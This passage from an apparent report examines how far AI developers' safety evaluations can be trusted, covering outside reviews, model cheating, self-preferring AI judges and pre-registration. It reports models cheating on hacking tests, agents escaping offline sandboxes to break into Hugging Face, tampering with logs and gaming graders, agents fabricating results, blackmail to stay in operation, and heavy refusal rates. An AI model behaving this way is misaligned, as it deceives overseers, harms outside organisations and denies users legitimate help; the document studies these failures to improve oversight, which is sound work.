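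| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. A reader with only the table could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was either modest or dramatic, so much of the support for METR's conclusions must come from evidence the public cannot see.

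METR's page opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had been made. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

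That is a legitimate reason, and in this case possibly a safety reason too. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had explained that the company gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. But some of the redacted material bears on the most consequential question in the assessment, which is whether anything would stop research from accelerating further. METR found no clear bottleneck that would, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

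METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Two honest reviewers might interpret the evidence differently, and without seeing it, readers cannot tell which one they would agree with.

On the same day, METR published a shorter companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

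The review also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

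The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a reader checking it for false statements would have found none. But it left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, an omission that only someone with both versions could have noticed.

### What can a reviewer establish from evidence the developer supplied?

METR's reviews show that an outsider can use a developer's own material to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the public version matches the private one, and whether redactions hide anything important. Reviewers can also prompt the developer to recheck its own records by asking precise questions, as happened with the chain of thought.

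Reviewers can do much less about evidence that never reaches them. The developer may have withheld it, or may never have run the test that would have produced it. If a reviewer with complete evidence is as accurate as the single honest test run in the earlier example, their endorsement lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 5%.

Now suppose the developer's files contain signs of danger for only half of the dangerous models. The reviewer still objects to 80% of that half, but to only 5% of the other half, the same rate as for safe models. An endorsement then only lowers the chance of danger to about 13%, even though the reviewer is as skilled and honest as before and the endorsement would read the same.

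In all of the reviews described here, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. The risk may have been low each time, but a reviewer who saw only half of the warning signs would also agree most of the time. METR did contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is evidence that it was not simply deferring. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, went further than the review. Mowshowitz quotes her view, based on METR's assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Readers cannot tell from either disagreement how complete the underlying material was.

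If reviewers could interview randomly chosen employees and select the raw data they examine, the developer would no longer decide what they see. METR moved in that direction, from interviewing one employee in the pilot to analysing internal data itself in November. When evidence must stay secret, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers say it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A second team could also review the same secret material and reach a verdict before seeing the first team's. If the teams disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusion depended on who reviewed the material.

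## What happens when the model under test can cheat, or helps to grade the test?

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report because Anthropic knew what was in both. But a test can also go wrong without anyone at the company knowing. A capable model may get the answers without doing the task, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Developers also use their own models to write tasks, run tests and grade answers. A model that makes a mistake may overlook the same mistake when grading.

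### Models that cheat on capability tests

All five models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks some of the time. Each task hid a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated environment, and the model had to hack its way to it within set limits. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut that broke the rules or went outside those limits. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates:

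| Model | Share of 475 runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Some models searched the web for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not the target or probed the test software for the answer. AISI used another language model to find the attempts. That model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

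A success is generally easier to trust than a failure, except when the model can cheat. Unlike working exploit code, a flag proves only that the model obtained the right string, which it may have found on the web.

Asking a model about its behavior afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

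Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a success rate of 50% instead of AISI's 80%. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

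| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but that can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust but published them all, letting readers see that one scoring decision could change the result more than twentyfold.

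METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The model's cheating therefore made METR, an outside evaluator, more dependent on the developer's own numbers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was running the test internally, with reduced safeguards, to find out what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

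The design of the test seems to have contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during it. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They kept going because they had inferred from the test's public documentation that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores, and anyone who took those scores at face value would have counted the earlier cheating as success.

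OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises over a total of six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats and also tried to tamper with logs, which a reviewer would normally use to check whether a model had cheated.

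### When a model recognises a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of real tasks but never sabotages tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see sabotage in only 1% of them. An outside evaluator who runs the same test will get the same 1% as the developer. The evaluator's independence removes the motive to prefer a low number, but it doesn't make the test harder for the model to recognise. An outsider may even get a worse estimate, because a developer can build realistic scenarios from its internal records while the outsider has to invent them.

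METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. METR also learned that the model had sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it would give little credit to a developer that had fixed the problem. METR says that evaluators cannot tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether a model has stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it, because they would need deep access to the developer's systems.

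A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public internet during a hacking exercise. The model noted in its written reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, so the company shares the blame. When a model believes it is in a simulation, a test may overstate how willing it would be to do the same thing knowingly.

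### When a developer's model grades the answers

Developers use AI judges because people cannot read everything a modern test produces. Anthropic's search for incidents like this one covered 141,006 test runs. But a judge may be biased toward answers from its own model family.

**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality deserves. A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need a separate measure of quality, usually human ratings. They also have to separate self-preference from general leniency. Suppose a judge passes 90% of its own answers where human raters would pass 80%, and 75% of other models' answers where human raters would pass 72%. It is 10 points too lenient with its own answers and 3 points too lenient with the others, so self-preference accounts for about 7 points.

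Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish a general bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own news summaries. The better a model recognised its own writing, the more it favoured it. Removing the names from answers may therefore not prevent the bias. These models are now several generations old and neither study concerned safety tests, so the figures cannot be used to correct a current system card.

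Using AI agents to run the tests adds another risk, which is that the agents may fabricate results. In May 2026, METR published a report on misbehaviour by AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results and trying to cover their tracks. A developer that lets agents run its safety tests has to check that the runs they report took place.

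### What would it take to check Anthropic's 26%?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

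A reader would first need to know what "led" means. If an engineer chooses the problem, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the engineer rejects the first two attempts, either could count as the leader. The unit also matters, because counting tasks, unlike counting hours or computing power, gives a small bug fix the same weight as a month-long project.

The reader would also need the judge's error rates. If the judge correctly recognises a share *h* of the work that Claude led, and wrongly credits Claude with a share *f* of the work that people led, then:

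```
reported share = (true share x h) + ((1 - true share) x f)
```

The same reported 26% could reflect quite different true shares:

| Claude-led work recognised (*h*) | Human-led work credited to Claude (*f*) | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 80% | 2% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 7.5% |

The February figure rules out some of these possibilities. If the judge had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work, the February figure would have been roughly 10% or more, not under 1%. So if Anthropic used the same judge and instructions in both months, the judge rarely erred in Claude's favour on February's work. It could still have become less accurate by August, because people and models probably shared more of the work by then, and shared work is harder to classify. This makes the increase more credible than the exact figure.

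People could check the figure by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the judge's answers. With 400 items, the margin of error on a 26% share would be about 4 percentage points. The raters would ideally come from outside the company, since employees also have a stake in the result. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measurements like this one.

### How well do the safeguards work?

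A judge model can be wrong even if it comes from a different developer than the model under test. The eight graders' estimates of Llama-3's attack success rate differed fourfold, which shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge even without self-preference. Judges from different companies may also miss the same errors if they were trained on similar text. Using several judges and publishing each one's result would at least show readers how much the choice mattered.

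Human checks have better support, because people can measure a judge's errors and correct them. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. This method is unavoidably limited to cheating that somebody had already noticed. AISI staff also read transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating inflated those results, but it warns that such checks slow its work and may become less effective as models improve.

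Published transcripts let outsiders apply their own judges and look for problems the developer did not consider. They are less useful if the model left out its reasoning or altered the logs, and developers often have reasons to withhold them. After its three incidents, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week and withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

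### What Anthropic found when it searched again

Anthropic discovered those incidents only because of OpenAI's. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet. By the next day, it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew the connection was open.

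Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems right for Anthropic, since the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. It is less true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were involved.

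A company also has to notice a failure before it can disclose it. Anthropic had the evidence for months and found it within about a day once it knew what to look for. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped, because staff who read 3,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only a 12% chance of seeing any of the six runs.

Sometimes one part of a company has evidence that another part needs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents posting messages to one another and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this behaviour was, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

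Outside evaluators have had similar trouble with their own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) reports 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began.

Reviewers therefore need to ask a developer how it knows its answers are correct. If METR had asked Anthropic in June whether its offline cybersecurity tests were really offline, Anthropic could have honestly said yes and been wrong.

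## Can pre-registration make a developer's own tests credible?

**Pre-registration** addresses a developer's freedom to make choices after seeing some of the results. Before running a test, the developer publishes a dated plan stating what it will measure, how it will score the answers and what it will conclude from each possible result. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, who propose a protocol for AI testing in *PREP-Eval*, point out that testers can still depart from the plan or run extra analyses. Readers can then see which analyses the testers planned and which they added later. No such plan would have revealed an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about.

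Pre-registration would help the honest developer in the earlier worked example, which ran one version of a test but could not show that it hadn't run five. If it had named that version in advance, and readers believed it had not tried out versions privately beforehand, its "not dangerous" report would have lowered their estimate of the chance of danger to 5% instead of 10%. But pre-registration does not fix a weak test, because a developer can register one, run it exactly as planned and truthfully report a reassuring result.

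### What happened when heart trials had to register

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the same American government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

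Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Before 2000, they were freer to measure several outcomes and emphasise the best result. Of the 25 later trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If those 12 do not include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have claimed a benefit had researchers been able to choose the outcome afterwards. That is almost exactly the rate before 2000.

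Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and nearly all the later trials had drug company support, which should have produced more positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

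The dates in their data are another reason for caution. They counted a trial as registered if it had registered before publication, but 18 of the 25 had received funding before 2000, when the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened. Many of these trials must have registered partway through. That could still prevent a late change of outcome, but it makes the comparison between 57% and 8% less clean than it appears.

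Registered trials also stray from their plans. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, started with 559 published trials and excluded 170 that were never registered, were registered only after they ended, or had no clearly stated main outcome. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33%) had changed a main outcome between registration and publication. These trials reported effects 16% larger on average than the others (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%), although the gap nearly disappeared when the team left out trials with more than two groups.

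*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that the main outcome changed between registration and publication in 29% to 37% of studies. Many of the articles did not report whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these cases may be harmless.

Pointing out the changes has had limited effect. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. In 58 of them, the trial researchers had left out planned outcomes, switched them or added new ones without saying so. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. A register therefore needs someone who compares the final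 report with the plan and has the power to act on a mismatch.

### A model registration for a biological test

A drug company usually wants a positive result from a trial, and pre-registration makes it harder to get one by luck. But an AI developer often wants a null result from a safety test, meaning that its testers found no dangerous ability, and a small or half-hearted test can easily produce one. A registration for a safety test therefore has to put the burden of proof on the developer.

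The example below does this for a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. All the figures are invented.

```
REGISTRATION                          Filed March 1, before any run

CLAIM        Model M is worse than a typical virologist at finding
             out why a laboratory procedure failed.
MODEL        The final snapshot meant for release, in a version
             trained not to refuse. If M is retrained, file again.
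TASKS        All 200 questions in set Q. Testers prepare on 50
             separate practice questions.
ELICITATION  Four engineers work for six weeks on the practice
             questions, then freeze the prompts and tools.
             Budget: 10 million tokens per attempt.
RUNS         Five attempts at each question, and all of them count.
             After a technical fault, repeat the whole test and
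             publish both sets of results.
SCORING      Average share of correct answers. Two biologists grade
             them, mixed with human answers and unlabelled. If over
             2% are refusals or unreadable, the claim fails.
THRESHOLD    40%, the average score of 30 virologists.
DECISION     The claim holds only if the entire 95% confidence
             interval is below 40%. Otherwise, apply the safeguards
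             for a dangerous model.
PUBLICATION  Publish by June 1, whatever the result and even if M is
             never released. List each departure from this plan,
             with its date and the reason.
```

The decision rule removes the advantage of a small test. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the model has to score about 33% or less for the claim to hold. With only 50 questions, it would have to score about 27% or less. If the developer instead called the model dangerous only when it did significantly better than the virologists, a model could score 53% on the 50-question test and still pass.

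The rule doesn't establish whether six weeks of elicitation is enough. But if six weeks was too short, outside experts could say so in March, before anyone knew the result, and the developer could extend the work without seeming to give in to critics of a particular score.

### Safety frameworks as partial plans

A safety framework already contains part of such a plan, because the developer sets a threshold and a response before it tests the model. These commitments can change what a developer does, as when OpenAI paused some internal work before it launched Astra.

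Most of the other entries are usually missing. For example, neither Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 nor OpenAI's report on o3 included a full decision rule, so each company decided what the scores meant after seeing them.

Companies have also changed or reinterpreted their commitments. xAI came closest to registering a threshold, because its rule set a numerical limit for lying on the MASK test. But it announced an exception for coding models only after one had exceeded the limit, much as a medical researcher might exclude patients after seeing their results. OpenAI likewise gave a narrower reading of a safeguard requirement only after GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to trigger it.

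Anthropic's February 2026 revision was different because it removed a consequence, the promise to pause development. This weakened the commitment, but it may also have led to more honest testing by easing the pressure that Karnofsky described. The more a bad result would hurt a developer, the more important it is that the developer commit to the tasks and scoring beforehand. A company could remain free to revise its framework and still apply the old version to any model it has already begun to test.

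### Publishing the assumptions as well

A developer can follow its plan and still measure the wrong thing. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. In the model registration, one such assumption is that someone who wants to make a weapon needs help with failed procedures.

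Their proposal also covers forecasts about the next model. Developers watch for precursor abilities, weaker skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear early enough for testers to notice them and the company to stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities will be, or whether there will be one.

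They want regulators to halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold. They also believe developers cannot currently justify several of these assumptions, so applying the proposal literally would probably stop much frontier development. Many people who favour better testing would reject that. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the threat of a halt, because experts could criticise them before the developer had a result to defend.

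### Has anyone pre-registered an AI safety test?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a system for reporting AI test results that draws on a review of 52 papers, has the most detailed list of what testers should register. Under this system, testers register their plans in two stages. Before anyone builds the test, they register its purpose, the types of task and the criteria for choosing them. Once the test exists, but before anyone runs it, they add hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules, expected scores and the comparisons they promise to report. During the run, they record each departure from the plan, with the time and reason. The final report should also disclose whether they tested earlier versions of the model without publishing the results.

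Reuel and colleagues applied their system to public records for 635 benchmarks and found no link to a pre-registration for any of them. Some plans may exist without a link, since the records come from sources that were not designed to collect them. But even with a plan, the published results would often be hard to compare with it. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders reported 17% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers reported none.

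In *PREP-Eval*, Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on five studies that other researchers had already carried out and one hypothetical case, so the paper does not yet supply real examples either. They note that AISI has said it uses pre-registration in its own work. There appears to be no public case of a frontier developer registering a complete plan for a dangerous-capability test before running it.

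Outsiders have pre-registered at least one large trial with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI models. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The registered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without.

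The registration mattered because the results could have been reported in different ways. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. A researcher who wanted an alarming result could have led with this statistically significant difference. A developer might have preferred to report only that the main outcome showed "no significant difference", although its confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Under a decision rule like the one in the model registration, the trial could not have supported a claim that AI less than doubles a novice's chance of success.

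Hong and colleagues reported all of this. They also pooled the tasks in an analysis they labelled post hoc, meaning they had not planned it, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They registered their detailed statistical plan before they learned which participants had used AI. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the trial is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current systems.

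### Could a developer get round a registered plan?

Good elicitation depends on trial and error, so fixing every prompt in advance would make the test weaker. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* discusses a similar difficulty in machine learning, where choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive, and proposes a two-part protocol. Elicitation could work the same way. Testers would first register their budget, practice questions and stopping rule, such as working for at least six weeks and stopping once two weeks in a row add less than one point to the practice score. Then, before trying the real questions, they would register the prompts and tools they had settled on. They should also be free to continue after the registered test, as long as the later results can count only as evidence against the claim of safety.

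A plan for a biological test could be dangerous, because it might describe the steps where weapon-makers most often fail. Carro and colleagues allow testers to keep a registration private or share it only with a secure third party. Testers can also seal a plan by publishing a short code that would expose any later change to it. But if the whole plan is hidden, outside experts cannot criticise its elicitation budget. The developer should therefore seal only the hazardous part and publish the rest. In the model registration, the hazardous part is the content of the 200 questions.

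It is harder to stop a developer from running the test privately and registering it afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could ask for small changes to the plan, so that existing results would no longer fit it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger remedy, in which researchers register a study now and run the deciding test on a model that has not yet been released. Outsiders can do this easily, but a developer has access to its own unreleased models, so it would have to register before training produced the final snapshot. It could still try the test on earlier snapshots, which may behave much like the final one.

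How much a rehearsal helps depends on why the test fails. Suppose the developer privately tries the five versions from the earlier example and registers one that missed the danger. If the miss was bad luck, a fresh run has the usual 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, and a reassuring result still lowers the chance of danger to 5%. If that version misses this particular model every time, the registered test will miss it too. The result is then no stronger evidence than the best of five, which leaves the chance of danger at 14%. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see the records of every run on the model.

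A developer could also register ten sealed plans and reveal only the one with the best result. If the tests erred independently, the chance of danger after a reassuring report would still be 18%, barely below the original 20%. A complete registry would prevent this. It would give every plan a public number and date, even if the contents were sealed, and require a result or an explanation by a deadline. Readers would notice a missing result and could reasonably hold it against the developer.

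Medical journals have helped enforce trial registration. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required registration in advance since 2005, but many trials are still registered late or not at all. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject them for failing to register their tests. Pressure to register would have to come from regulators or customers who refused to rely on unregistered tests.

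## Can outsiders repeat the test, or set one the developer has not seen?

A developer that registers its plan still runs the test itself, so readers depend on its account of what happened. Outsiders can check that account by rescoring the developer's transcripts, rerunning the same test on the same model, or writing a new test of the same claim. Each check exposes different decisions the developer made in testing.

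| Check | What an outsider needs | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring the transcripts | Every transcript and the scoring rules | Grader errors, a convenient cutoff, cheating counted as success | Weak elicitation, runs the developer left out |
| Rerunning the test | The tasks, the settings and the same model | Lucky or selected runs, faulty software, undisclosed settings | Unsuitable tasks, weak elicitation that the outsider copies |
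| Writing a new test | Access to the model and a clear statement of the claim | Unsuitable tasks, weak elicitation, training on the original questions | The reason for any disagreement |

Rescoring is easiest because it needs no access to the model, and it can change a result a lot, as it did with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An exact rerun of a test repeats the original's weaknesses. For example, an outsider who kept AISI's lower token limit on its cybersecurity tasks would underestimate the model just as much.

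A new test can find such a weakness. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave in simulated conversations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a more realistic simulation that the institute built on Petri, in which the model works as a coding agent inside an AI company. The institute used it to test three Claude models. But if a new test gives a different result from the developer's, the cause could be the scenarios, the tools or the scoring, and outsiders may have to rerun the original test to find out which.

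### What a rerun requires

To rerun a test, an outsider needs the tasks, the full prompts, the tools, the settings, the number of runs and the exact version of the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which documents part of a difficult mathematics test, shows how much detail this requires. Epoch publishes its code and the complete prompt. The model may use up to a million tokens but must answer once it reaches 660,000. It can use eight extra software libraries, whose version numbers Epoch lists, and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, so a 40-second calculation that would succeed with a longer limit would fail here.

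However, Epoch has published only 12 of the test's 338 problems. If a model solves half of those 12, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so outsiders can repeat Epoch's method but cannot confirm its scores.

In the public records that Reuel and colleagues examined, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat them. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers cannot check this if the settings are missing.

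Developers also alter published tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its report on o3, to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but an outsider who ran the published version would not have been repeating OpenAI's test.

Access to the model is often the largest obstacle to repeating a test. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders have to use an API, which lets their software send questions to the company's servers. The company can update or retire the model, and outsiders usually cannot verify which version answered unless the company provides cryptographic proof. Safeguards on the public version may block the test questions, and some questions are too hazardous to share. A developer could remove several of these obstacles by giving vetted outsiders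 access to the exact version it tested, without safeguards, for a year or two.

### How many tasks does it take to see a difference?

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 50% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, and an outsider suspects the true figure is 60%. The calculation below gives how many tasks each must run to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 95% confidence level. The constant 7.85 combines those two requirements.

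```
tasks = 7.85 x (0.50 x 0.50 + 0.60 x 0.40) / (0.60 - 0.50)^2
      = 7.85 x 0.49 / 0.01
      = about 385
```

Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,560 tasks, while detecting a gap of 20 points would take only about 90. Running each task several times reduces the noise from the model's randomness but does not make a small set of tasks more representative.

The formula assumes that the developer and the outsider use different tasks. A rerun on the same tasks needs fewer of them, because hard and easy tasks affect both scores alike. If the two runs gave different results on 20% of tasks, about 155 tasks would be enough to detect the 10-point gap. If the test is much smaller, an outsider's finding of "no significant difference" does not confirm the developer's score.

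### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

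OpenAI's jailbreak test took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". To test for scheming, OpenAI put each model through 13 scenarios 100 times. In one, the model could keep its research funding only if a success rate stayed low, and OpenAI checked whether the model would plant bugs in the scoring code.

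Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Claude-based agents generated thousands of them. An investigator agent also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic found no egregious misalignment, though every model attempted blackmail to stay in operation in some of its artificial scenarios.

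The two sets of tests gave different impressions of the same models:

| Subject | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | o4-mini scored slightly better than the Claude models | o4-mini was much more willing than the Claude models to help |
| Refusals | Claude models refused up to 70% of factual questions, far more than o3 or o4-mini | o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme scenarios |
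| Scheming and sabotage | Almost no difference between the companies | Claude models succeeded more often at hidden sabotage, mainly because they were more capable agents |

Both companies could be right about o4-mini, since a model that resists disguised questions may still give in during a long conversation. The results on refusals are also compatible, because OpenAI asked for obscure facts without allowing web search, and Claude often declined to guess. Reading only one report would have given a poor idea of which models refuse too much.

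Each company said its tests did not compare the models fairly. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which made the tests harder for those models than for Claude. Anthropic used Claude to score much of the output, and most of its tests ran on software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out the model o3-pro because it did not work with Anthropic's tools.

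These biases mostly favoured Claude, as did Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes its finding that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures more credible. OpenAI also published a correction that helped its rival. After reading many of the apparent failures in its jailbreak test, it concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, and the grader counted Claude Opus 4's advice on lawful screening as a successful attack.

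The exercise was too late to affect any release decision because it covered models that people were already using. OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-5, before the results came out.

### Why there has been no second exchange

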